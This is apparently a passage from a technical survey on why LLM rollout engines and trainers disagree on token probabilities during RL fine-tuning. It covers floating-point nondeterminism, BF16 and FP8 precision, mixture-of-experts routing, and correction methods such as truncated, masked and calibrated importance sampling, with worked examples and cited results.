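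As resets become more frequent, the reference policy turns into a proximal policy. The exponent $kR/\beta$ grows without limit, so $\beta$ no longer determines where the policy ends up and affects only how fast it gets there. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen et al., 2025) derives a policy gradient step from an objective with a KL penalty toward the current iterate. In that derivation, the penalty's coefficient affects only the step size.

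Zhang and colleagues use such a moving reference. They replace it after a set number of optimizer steps or when the average KL divergence passes a target, and they also use it as the denominator of their importance ratio. They call it a reference policy, but it serves as the proximal policy and, apart from engine discrepancy, as the behavior policy too. Like any KL penalty toward a proximal policy, theirs would have no effect if the program reset the reference before every gradient step.

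Even with a reset in every round, the anchor and the behavior policy can differ. Huang and colleagues analyze a version that draws fresh answers from the current policy at each gradient step, while the penalty stays centered on the policy from the start of the round. Sampling this way removes the need for importance weights, but their convergence argument still depends on the penalty.

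## Why the rollout engine and the trainer disagree

With identical weights, the rollout engine and the trainer usually disagree only slightly about a token's probability, but for some tokens they disagree completely. When Yao, Liu and colleagues (August 2025) compared vLLM with FSDP on Qwen2.5-32B, vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1 and FSDP gave the same tokens a probability of 0.

Such tokens distort the gradient badly. A logit is the score the network gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The derivative of $\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ with respect to the token's own logit is $1-\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. A token with probability 1 should contribute nothing, because its probability can't rise. But if the trainer gives it a probability of 0, the derivative is 1, the largest possible value. The behavior weight would be close to 0 and would cancel this contribution,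 but standard PPO doesn't include that weight.

Yao and colleagues first suspected that vLLM caused the mismatch and patched it in two places. One patch made it return the probabilities it had actually sampled from, which its version 1 engine did not support. The other computed the output layer, which produces the logits, in 32-bit precision (FP32). *MiniMax-M1* (2025) had already traced most of the error in a different model to that layer. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the patches narrowed the gap but did not close it, so the group used truncated importance sampling to correct for the rest.

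In the same 2026 lecture, the largest difference in probability was 1.0 for the 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.4 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model on easier problems. The largest difference within an answer grew when the two programs split the model across GPUs more differently. It also grew with the length of the answer, partly because a longer answer has more chances to contain an extreme token.

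The average gap is tiny by comparison. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) compared SGLang with Megatron on answers to 2,048 mathematics problems. For Qwen3-8B, the estimated KL divergence was only 0.00064 per token, but that adds up to 3.2 over a 5,000-token answer.

### Where the gap comes from

A cause can change the distribution that the engine samples from, the probability that it reports, or the tokens that the trainer receives.

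| Cause | What it changes | Remedy at the source |
|---|---|---|
| Order of floating-point sums | The sampler | Kernels with a fixed order of addition |
| BF16 rounding | The sampler | A more precise format, or rounding in the same places |
| Quantized rollouts | The sampler | Quantizing the trainer's forward pass too |
| Expert routing | The sampler | Replaying the engine's choices in the trainer |
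| Top-p or temperature missing from the logged probabilities | The report | Logging the distribution that the engine drew from |
| Retokenized text | The token sequence | Passing token IDs instead of text |

**Floating-point sums.** Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A kernel, the GPU program for one operation such as a matrix multiplication, adds up thousands of products for each number it outputs.

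Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the order of additions changes because kernels split a sum differently depending on the batch size, which depends on how many other requests the engine is handling. People often blame GPU cores that finish at unpredictable times, but these don't change the order in a language model's forward pass, where running the same batch twice gives identical bits.

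Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the engine always picks the most likely token. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The trainer adds numbers in yet another order. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that the trainer processes all the tokens of an answer in parallel, while the engine generates them one by one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change a model's answers.

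**BF16 rounding.** Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format so coarse that the next number after 1 is about 1.008. The rollout engine and the trainer may round at different points. Suppose an intermediate result of 1.0035 is then multiplied by 3. A program that rounds before multiplying gets 3, while one that rounds only afterward gets about 3.016. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) found such differences between vLLM and Hugging Face's training code in three parts of Qwen models. They arise when one program merges several operations into a single kernel that keeps intermediate results in FP32.

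*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) models the combined effect of these numerical differences as a small, bounded change to each logit. Such a small change can't explain the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the rollout engine and the trainer. If no logit changes by more than $\epsilon$, a token's log odds change by at most $2\epsilon$, so moving a probability from 0.99 to 0.01 requires a change of at least 4.6 in some logit. Rounding a logit between 16 and 32 to BF16 changes it by at most about 0.06. The largest differences must therefore come from errors that grew as they passed through the network, or from something other than rounding.

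**Quantized rollouts.** Generating text takes about 70% of training time, so some systems speed it up by quantizing the engine's weights, and sometimes its intermediate results, to 8 or even 4 bits. The engine then samples from a noticeably different model than the trainer's. In the small-model test by Yao and colleagues, 8-bit rollouts raised the largest difference between the engine and the trainer from about 0.4 to about 1.0.

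Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *QaRL* that the errors build up over long answers and that quantized engines sometimes drift into repetitive, garbled text. Tokens in such text have very low probabilities, which makes their ratios unstable. Raising a token's probability by 0.03 gives a ratio of 1.04 if it starts at 0.77, but 2.5 if it starts at 0.02.

**Expert routing.** Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding error can change which one the router picks, sending the token through a different network. Ma and colleagues found that about 10% of routing decisions in Qwen3-30B-A3B differed between SGLang and Megatron, and that 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two engines'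 token probabilities was 0.0015 per token, 2.4 times that of the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. Tokens whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in the ordinary model.

An engine that samples with top-p or a temperature may log the token probabilities it had before applying those settings. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.80 and token B 0.20. At a temperature of 0.6, which favors likely tokens, the engine draws B only 9% of the time. If the engine logs 0.20 for B and the trainer also computes 0.20, the behavior weight for B is 1 when it should be about 2.2.

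In this example the logged probabilities match the trainer's exactly, so a comparison would show no gap. Correcting the log could therefore make the measured gap larger. To avoid this problem, Qi and colleagues and Ke and colleagues both measured the gap at a temperature of 1 without top-p, so their figures reflect only numerics.

**Retokenized text.** An engine might generate "un" and "happy" as separate tokens. If the program passes only the text to the trainer, the trainer's tokenizer may turn "unhappy" into a single token, which the engine never sampled. The logged probabilities then don't match the trainer's tokens. Li and colleagues recommend passing the token IDs. They also warn that if a system filters answers by reward or postpones long ones, the batch is no longer a fair sample from the behavior policy, and token probabilities don't reveal this.

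### Removing the gap at its source

The fixes for reporting and tokenization are simple bookkeeping, but the numerical ones involve a cost or a compromise.

| Fix | Study | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, with a matching trainer | Thinking Machines | KL divergence of 0, against about 0.001 in a run with ordinary kernels and a correction | Generation took 42 seconds instead of 26 |
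| FP16 in both programs | Qi and colleagues | Mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller | No loss of speed, but a narrower range of numbers |
| FP32 output layer | *MiniMax-M1* | Correlation between the two sets of probabilities rose from about 0.9 to about 0.99 | More computation in one layer |
| Rounding in the same places (position encoding only) | Ke and colleagues | KL divergence 3% to 22% lower | 0.9% to 2.0% more time for training computation |
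| Router replay | Ma and colleagues | KL divergence halved, to 0.00075 | Steps take 3.45% longer |
| Quantized forward pass in the trainer | Gu and colleagues | Average mathematics score of 51.2, against 45.7 when only the engine is quantized | Score slightly below the 52.1 of BF16, but training is 1.3 times faster |

All of these fixes have an advantage over correcting the loss with importance weights. Qi and colleagues argue that the weights can remove the bias from the gradient, but training still optimizes the model as the trainer computes it, while users get it as an inference engine computes it.

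Most of the training experiments used mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, which limits what they show about RLHF. But for a given set of weights, the size of the gap between the rollout engine and the trainer doesn't depend on the reward.

**Batch-invariant kernels** add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, for example, the kernel always uses three blocks of 256 tokens and one of 232, whereas a standard kernel chooses the number of blocks according to the load. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

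This only makes the engine consistent with itself. Thinking Machines also had to modify the trainer so that its results matched the engine's bit for bit. Training on mathematics then went smoothly without any correction, whereas with ordinary kernels and no correction the reward collapsed around step 318.

The kernels were not fully optimized, so the table may overstate the slowdown, although Gu and colleagues say that exact agreement usually slows things down by about a factor of two. Batch invariance also doesn't fix the order of sums that a system splits across GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* extends the fixed order to those sums and reaches zero divergence between vLLM and FSDP.

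**FP16** is an older 16-bit format that keeps 10 binary digits after the leading 1, while BF16 keeps 7, so FP16 numbers are eight times as finely spaced. But the largest FP16 number is only about 66,000. To keep small gradients from rounding to zero, the trainer multiplies the loss by a large factor and divides the gradients by it afterward.

Qi and colleagues compared FP16 with BF16 on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% accuracy in one training library and 84% in another, then collapsed. With FP16, it reached nearly 100%. Training was also stable with BF16 in the trainer and FP32 in the engine, but generation was almost three times slower.

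Qi and colleagues conclude that low precision is the root cause. Experiments by Ke and colleagues suggest that agreement between the engine and the trainer matters more. They compared compiled code, which merges operations into larger kernels, with uncompiled code. Training in BF16 was stable when the engine and trainer were both compiled or both uncompiled, and collapsed when only one was compiled. In two of three models, making only the trainer's activation function more precise increased the gap between the engine and the trainer. FP16 probably works because its rounding errors are small enough that it hardly matters where they occur.

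FP16 also isn't always practical. Gu and colleagues got invalid gradients when they stored the trainer's weights in it, and Qi and colleagues expect that very large models may exceed its range.

MiniMax-M1's reward did not grow until MiniMax switched the model's output layer to FP32, after which it rose steadily. The cause was unusually large values in that layer, which didn't appear in the company's smaller models with standard attention. This probably explains why the same change only partly helped Yao and colleagues.

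**Router replay** records which experts the engine chose for each token and makes the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still computes how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router continues to learn. In one comparison by Ma and colleagues, GRPO with one update per batch crashed at step 60 without replay, but was still stable at step 180 with it. The best average score was 71.8 with replay and 62.2 without.

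An earlier version of the idea replayed the choices from the trainer's own pass before the update. That version aligns the current policy with the proximal policy but leaves both different from the behavior policy. It therefore has no effect when there is only one update per batch.

The benefit of replay and the time it adds vary between systems. *Relax* (2026) found that replay reduced the mismatch by about 38%, but the reward followed the same course either way. Replay made steps take 32% longer in the verl library and 1.9% longer in Relax's own system, which moves the routing data in the background.

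**Quantization-aware training** keeps the quantized engine and changes the trainer to match it. The trainer keeps its weights in BF16, but quantizes a copy for each forward pass and multiplies with the same low-bit arithmetic as the engine. Rounding has no useful derivative, so the backward pass ignores it. Gu and colleagues don't try to make the trainer and engine match bit for bit, and they use a behavior weight to correct for the remaining gap. Their method also adds clipping for garbled answers, so the closer match may not explain the whole gain in score.

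### Does the gap stay fixed or grow?

Li and colleagues found that the numerical part of the gap stayed roughly constant over 40 training steps. This suggests that engine discrepancy adds a nearly fixed bias to every update.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that the gap between the rollout engine and the trainer grows with optimization. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with one gradient step per batch, so repeated updates added no staleness. They measured the gap as the average absolute difference between the log probabilities the two programs gave a whole answer. Around step 300, the gap surged and accuracy collapsed. With a learning rate ten times lower, the gap stayed small.

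A fixed rounding error wouldn't change with the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that training moves the weights into regions where the network amplifies rounding errors. A lower learning rate might just take longer to reach such regions, but they note that the slower run's learning curve was not simply a stretched version of the faster run's.

Longer answers make the problem worse even if the error per token doesn't change. For rewards of 0 or 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that

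$$\|g_\mu - g_\pi\| \le 2B\,\Delta_{\max}\,T^2,$$

where $g_\mu$ is the uncorrected gradient on the engine's samples, $g_\pi$ is the gradient on samples from the trainer's policy, and $T$ is the length of the answer. $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance between the two programs at any token, and $B$ limits the size of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. One factor of $T$ comes from adding up the errors at each token, and the other from earlier differences leading to different contexts later in the answer.

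Around step 100, the model's answers grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, which raises the upper bound on the bias by a factor of 9 to 16. The bias itself may grow much less. The gap surged about 200 steps later, so the longer answers alone don't explain the surge.

Zhang and colleagues use the jump in length as an early warning. Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. They set the interval to about 1.8 times the step at which the jump occurs. For the 4-billion-parameter model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps kept training stable, but 250 was too long. For an 8-billion-parameter model, where the jump came near step 90, an interval of 160 worked best and accuracy declined with 204. The factor of 1.8 is based on these two models and one dataset, so it may not hold elsewhere.

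With a constant learning rate, FP16 training collapsed much as BF16 training had, and the schedule stabilized it too. The FP16 collapse conflicts with the results of Qi and colleagues, though the two groups used different models and data. FP16 makes the gap smaller but doesn't remove it, so a process that amplifies errors could still make it large eventually.

Other studies also found a growing gap in runs that failed. In one such run by Ma and colleagues, the engine's and trainer's probabilities eventually differed by more than a factor of two on over 10% of tokens. With router replay, that share stayed below 0.01%. Qi and colleagues saw the gap grow before each collapse and suggest monitoring it.

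The runs with exact agreement suggest that a growing gap helps cause the collapse and isn't only a symptom of training that is already failing. Thinking Machines' run didn't collapse, and neither did runs in which Ke and colleagues used the same code for generation and training, although their ordinary BF16 runs did. Calling the problem one of optimization instead of precision therefore goes too far.

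The two positions are compatible if the gap and the updates reinforce each other. The gap biases the updates, and after enough of them the weights may reach a region where the gap is larger. Li and colleagues kept their runs to 40 steps so that they could measure training that had not collapsed, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw the surge at 300 steps. A feedback loop would also explain why either a lower learning rate or closer numerical agreement can prevent a collapse. The agreement doesn't have to be close on average. Matching only the rounding in the position encoding prevented a collapse in all four models that Ke and colleagues trained, although it left most of the KL divergence in place.

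## Correcting the gap with truncated and masked importance sampling

The fixes that act on the engine or the trainer usually leave part of the gap in place. Importance weights can correct the gradient for what remains. The simplest case is REINFORCE, the policy gradient without a clip. The engine draws the tokens from $\mu$, so an average over those tokens needs the ratio $\pi_\theta/\mu$ to become an average under the current policy:

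$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\mu(a)}\,\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\right].$$

PPO's clipped objective assumes samples from $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, so the same step multiplies the objective by $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\mu$. This ratio is the behavior weight in the full loss. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) caps it at a constant $C$.

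Yao and colleagues proposed this correction for the engine gap in August 2025, and within weeks several open-source training libraries had added it.

The weight is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. In PPO this happens automatically, because $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ and $\mu$ are stored numbers. In REINFORCE the weight contains $\pi_\theta$, so the code has to exclude it from differentiation explicitly. Differentiating the whole product $w\,\hat{A}\log\pi_\theta$ would make the factor on $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ equal to $w\,\hat{A}\,(1+\log\pi_\theta)$. For a token with probability 0.28, $1+\log 0.28 \approx -0.27$, so a positive advantage would push the token's probability down. The same sign error affects every token with a probability below about 0.37. Li's general reason for keeping the weight constant is that it determines how much a sample counts and isn't itself something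 training should increase.

### Why the sampler does not belong inside the clip

People often suggest dropping the separate weight and putting $\mu$ in the denominator of the clipped ratio instead. Yao and colleagues call this PPO-IS, and verl's bypass mode uses the same objective. It differs from TIS because a capped token still contributes to the gradient with weight $C$, while a clipped token contributes nothing.

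Take a token to which the engine gave probability 0.01 and the trainer gives 0.05, before any update on the batch. The proximal ratio is 1, the behavior weight is 5, and the factor on the token's gradient depends on the method:

| Method | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| No behavior weight | 1 | −1 |
| $\mu$ inside the clip | 0 | −5 |
| Exact behavior weight | 5 | −5 |
| TIS with a cap of 2 | 2 | −2 |

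As in the earlier example with $\mu$ as the anchor, the token starts outside the band, and the clip blocks updates in only one direction. Li calls bypass mode mathematically correct, whereas Yao and colleagues call PPO-IS biased relative to the PPO gradient. Both descriptions are correct, because the ratio corrects for the sampler wherever the clip is inactive, but the band is centered on the engine's probability, which is the wrong center for a few tokens.

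Yao and colleagues compared all four methods by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with PPO on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems. Only TIS worked consistently. Without a behavior weight, the policy's entropy could collapse, leaving the model nearly deterministic. The exact weight amplified gradient noise and made training unstable.

Using both corrections corrects for the sampler twice, and the error can be large. In the two-answer example with a 50/50 sampler, the correct weights are 1.6 and 0.4. Applying them twice gives 2.56 and 0.16. The estimated average reward is then half of 2.56, or 1.28, even though no answer has a reward above 1.

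This mistake is easy to make in a configuration file. One of Li's examples turns on bypass mode, the clipped loss and token weights together, but verl avoids the double correction by leaving the weights out of the loss in that case. SWIFT's formula multiplies the weight $\pi_\theta/\mu$ by a clipped $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. Read literally, it counts every update within the batch twice, except on the first gradient step, when $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{old}}$.

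### What the cap costs

The cap is much older than language-model training. Edward Ionides analyzed it in *Truncated Importance Sampling* (2008), where the cap rises with the number of samples so that the bias approaches zero. DeepMind's IMPALA (2018), which trained game-playing agents on data from many asynchronous workers, capped its importance ratios at a constant. TIS also uses a constant, so its bias doesn't vanish with more data.

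The size of the bias follows from the definition. Multiplying the capped weight by $\mu$ gives $\min(\pi_{\text{prox}},\,C\mu)$, so each token counts as if its probability were the smaller of $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ and $C\mu$. For the example token, that is 0.02 instead of 0.05. Suppose the program is estimating how often the trainer's policy picks this token, from samples that the engine drew in the same context:

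| Treatment | Average estimate | Variance of one sample | Typical error, 100 samples | Typical error, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| Weight capped at 2 | 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| Exact weight of 5 | 0.05 | 0.248 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| Token dropped if its weight exceeds 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

(The typical error is the square root of the squared bias plus the variance of the average.)

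Capping works best only from 43 to 231 samples. With fewer samples, omitting the weight is better, and with more, the exact weight is better. A training batch rarely contains the same context twice, but a gradient averages over millions of tokens. If the bias pushes the weights in the same direction at many of those tokens, it adds up, while the noise averages out. The best cap therefore depends on the batch size and on how often the engine and trainer differ greatly, which may be why practice varies. FlashRL, a software package for training on quantized rollouts, uses a cap of 2 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 8 for a 32-billion-parameter model in its example scripts.

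### Weighting tokens or whole answers

A token's importance weight corrects for how that token was sampled, but not for how the context before it was sampled. According to Li, the remaining bias grows like $T^2\Delta_{\max}$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, which is the same order as Zhang and colleagues' bound for an uncorrected gradient.

Weighting the whole answer by the product of its token ratios removes the bias entirely, but according to Li and Liu, the variance can then grow like $(1+\chi^2)^T$, where $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, is the average squared ratio minus 1. They consider the bias of token weights tolerable only if the gap comes entirely from updates that a clip can control, with no contribution from expert routing or engine numerics. As a compromise, they cap the product.

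In Li's example of a ratio of 1.1 at every token, the weights of long answers exceed any reasonable cap. But this can't be the typical case. Averaged over the engine's own samples, the ratio $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\mu$ is exactly 1, because the trainer's probabilities also sum to 1. If it is 1.1 for some tokens, it has to be below 1 for others. Li's own formula for the logarithm shows which side wins:

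$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prox}}) \le 0.$$

The log of the product therefore tends to fall as an answer gets longer. If the engine samples each of two tokens half the time and the trainer assigns them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the ratios are 1.1 and 0.9. A typical 100-token answer has fifty of each, so the product is $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$.

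With the divergence of 0.00064 per token that Ma and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B, whole answers would get weights like these if the token ratios were independent and free of extreme values:

| Tokens in the answer | Median weight | Below 0.5 | Above 2 | Average weight after a cap of 2 | Effective sample size without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 4% | 2% | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 48% | 12% | 0.76 | 0.28 |
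| 5,000 | 0.04 | 84% | 6% | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| 20,000 | 0.000003 | 99% | 0.4% | 0.02 | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |

The effective sample size is the share of a batch that still carries information after weighting:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{(\text{mean of } w)^2}{\text{mean of } w^2}.$$

It is 1 when all weights are equal and $1/n$ when a single one of $n$ samples has all the weight.

So most long answers get weights close to zero, and a few get enormous ones that keep the average at 1. Li's warning still stands, for the opposite reason. A cap of 2 removes most of the rare large weights and nothing restores the small ones, so a 5,000-token answer counts on average 0.28 as much as it should, against 0.99 for a 100-token answer. Training then favors short answers. (The mean ratio is 1 only for answers that the trainer's policy has not yet learned from. After several updates on a batch, $\pi_\theta/\mu$ can be above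 1 for most tokens of a rewarded answer.)

Whole-answer weights are therefore more practical for short chat replies than for long reasoning.

Length normalization takes the $T$-th root of the product, which gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. This mean always stays near 1 and is no longer an importance weight, so Li uses it only to decide which answers to reject, with typical bounds of 0.999 and 1.001. If the token ratio were constant, these bounds would treat answers of every length the same. Real ratios fluctuate, however, and the fluctuations don't average out in a short answer, so normalization replaces the bias against long answers with a bias against short ones. With the figures for Qwen3-8B and the same simplified model, the bounds would keep about 22% of 100-token answers and 76% of 5,000-token answers.

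SWIFT, by contrast, multiplies the loss by the geometric mean, under the name "sequence-level weight". With SWIFT's default threshold of 2, the cap would take effect only if the trainer's token probabilities were on average twice the engine's across an answer, so this setting corrects very little in ordinary use.

### Dropping tokens and answers

Masked importance sampling sets a weight to zero when the ratio is out of bounds. IcePop does this token by token, with both a lower and an upper bound. In verl, a setting of "0.5_5.0" keeps weights between 0.5 and 5 and zeroes the rest. verl also has a separate rejection step that removes tokens from the batch, whereas a token zeroed by IcePop still counts in the denominator of the average loss.

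Sequence-level masking drops the whole answer. Li says verl's correction tools were motivated by *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a blog post that identified ignoring the sampler as a key cause of training collapse. verl's preset for sequence-level masking caps the product of an answer's token ratios and rejects answers whose product is outside 0.5 to 2. By the calculation above, this would reject 90% of 5,000-token answers, nearly all because the product is too small. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also rejects whole answers when the two policies differ by more than a set limit. verl can apply a similar test to the token where the policies differ most. For example, a limit of 2.5 on half the squared log ratio rejects any answer with a token ratio below 0.11 or above 9.4.

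Li recommends capping when the data is clean and the mismatch moderate, and masking when the mismatch is severe or the samples with high weights are likely to be garbage. In the table of errors for the example token, masking was never the best choice, because the calculation assumed that the ratio was correct. If the trainer gives a token probability 0.05 and the engine really sampled it with probability 0.01, the token deserves more weight than most, and masking it wastes good data. But a ratio of 5,000 on a token to which the trainer assigns a high probability probably means that something broke in one of the programs, and a cap of 2 would still give that token twice the weight of an ordinary one.

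DeepSeek's rule, which SWIFT also offers, averages $\log\mu - \log\pi_\theta$ over each answer's tokens and discards the answer if this average exceeds a threshold and the advantage is negative. These bad answers are already much less likely under the current policy than under the sampler, so the model would learn little from making them even less likely. Good answers stay in the batch however much the policies differ. According to SWIFT, answers with negative advantages are more likely to destabilize training when the policies differ a lot.

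### What TIS does for training

All the training experiments below use mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, so the gains from correcting the gap may differ in RLHF.

With ordinary BF16 rollouts, Yao and colleagues found that TIS improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the engine and trainer differed less, TIS didn't always help but did no harm. They suggest that the mismatch may be negligible on easy tasks, such as GSM8K with the 32-billion-parameter model.

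The gains are clearer with quantized rollouts. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with INT8 (8-bit integer) rollouts. Without TIS, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell well below that of BF16 rollouts. Adding TIS raised accuracy to the level of BF16 rollouts with TIS, which was higher than that of BF16 rollouts alone.

Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA got similar results in *FP8-RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rollouts in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, using answers of up to 20,000 tokens and one gradient step per batch. With TIS and a cap of 2, accuracy on AIME 2024 closely tracked the BF16 run, but it was noticeably lower without TIS. FP8 made generation 10–20% faster.

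For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, accuracy with FP8 rollouts also stayed close to accuracy with BF16, with a speedup of 30–50%. Qiu and colleagues used TIS in both runs, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to TIS. The divergence between engine and trainer grew throughout both runs, although accuracy stayed close to BF16's.

Matching a BF16 run is an incomplete test because BF16 runs have a mismatch of their own. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) sets a better standard with VeXact, a rollout engine that gives exactly the same token probabilities as the trainer. A VeXact run therefore shows what training would look like without the gap.

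The first experiment used REINFORCE with one update per batch, which removes the effect of clipping. With ordinary vLLM rollouts, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the AIME 2024 score reached 0.534.

The second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B using GRPO with four minibatches per batch:

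| Rollouts and loss | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM, trainer's probabilities in the clip | 0.87 to about 0.40 by step 650, partial recovery, near 0 after step 1665 |
| vLLM, engine's probabilities in the clip | Fell to about 0.4 without collapsing |
| vLLM, TIS and sequence rejection | Closely tracked VeXact |

The loss with the engine's probabilities in the clip failed even though it corrects for the sampler. The paper's explanation agrees with Qi and colleagues' objection to importance weights, that training improves the trainer's version of the model and some of the improvement doesn't carry over to the engine. In a short run on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage after an update, compared with none with VeXact.

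The successful correction capped token weights at 2 and rejected badly mismatched answers. The experiment didn't test TIS alone, so it isn't clear how much the cap contributed. Rejection worked better with the behavior weight, $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\mu$, than with the total ratio, $\pi_\theta/\mu$. The total ratio also grows as the policy learns, so a filter based on it discards some answers because the policy learned from them.

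The published formula sums K3 over all the tokens of an answer and rejects the answer if the sum exceeds 0.001. At the divergence that Ma and colleagues measured, a typical two-token answer would already exceed this limit. The experiment probably used the mean K3 per token instead, for which Li gives a usual range of 0.001 to 0.01.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model on mathematics. The paper also points out that choosing thresholds is still largely guesswork without a mismatch-free run for comparison.

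### A cap that depends on confidence

A fixed cap treats all tokens with a ratio of 2 alike, even though that ratio is more worrying for some tokens than for others. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the engine gives it 0.01, a small change in the logits explains the difference. If the trainer gives it 0.98 and the engine 0.49, something has gone badly wrong.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the size of the disagreement from the token's confidence. Let $p$ be the trainer's probability before the update and $q$ the engine's. The disagreement is the difference in log odds:

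$$\delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q},\qquad \frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\delta}.$$

The factor $1-p$ shrinks the effect of $\delta$ on confident tokens. On a mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that the distribution of $\delta$ hardly depends on confidence: the median stayed at zero, and the spread changed by less than a factor of two, while $1-p$ varied by six orders of magnitude. They therefore cap $e^\delta$ at $1+\lambda$ for every token. In terms of the ratio, this becomes

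$$w = \min\left(\frac{p}{q},\ 1+\lambda(1-p)\right).$$

They call the method calibrated importance sampling (CIS) and set $\lambda = 2.3$:

| Trainer's probability | CIS cap | CIS caps the weight if the engine's probability is below | TIS with a cap of 2 does so below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.19 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| 0.50 | 2.15 | 0.233 | 0.250 |
| 0.90 | 1.23 | 0.732 | 0.450 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.968 | 0.495 |

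For the token with $\mu = 0.01$ and $\pi_{\text{prox}} = 0.05$, CIS gives a weight of 3.19 instead of 2, closer to the exact 5. Its cap is looser than that of TIS for tokens with a probability below 0.565 and stricter above. For tokens with a probability near 1, the cap would be so close to 1 that rounding errors would trigger it, so CIS sets a minimum of 0.005 for $1-p$ in the formula. Without this floor, average accuracy in one experiment dropped from 34.8% to 29.0%.

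Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and three random seeds:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token weight | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| TIS, fixed cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
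| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Capped answer weight | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| Masked answer weight | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS has the highest average on all three models, but it leads IcePop by only 0.4 to 0.9 points, and the standard deviation across seeds is up to 0.7. Its score also seems to depend on the choice of $\lambda$. The other positive values that Yu and colleagues tested on the first model all scored between 32.5 and 34.1, just below IcePop.

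TIS gained less than a point over no correction on each model, so these runs are weaker evidence for it than the quantized runs. Weighting whole answers was not consistently better than weighting individual tokens. However, answers to grade-school problems are fairly short, and the bias of token weights should matter most for long answers.

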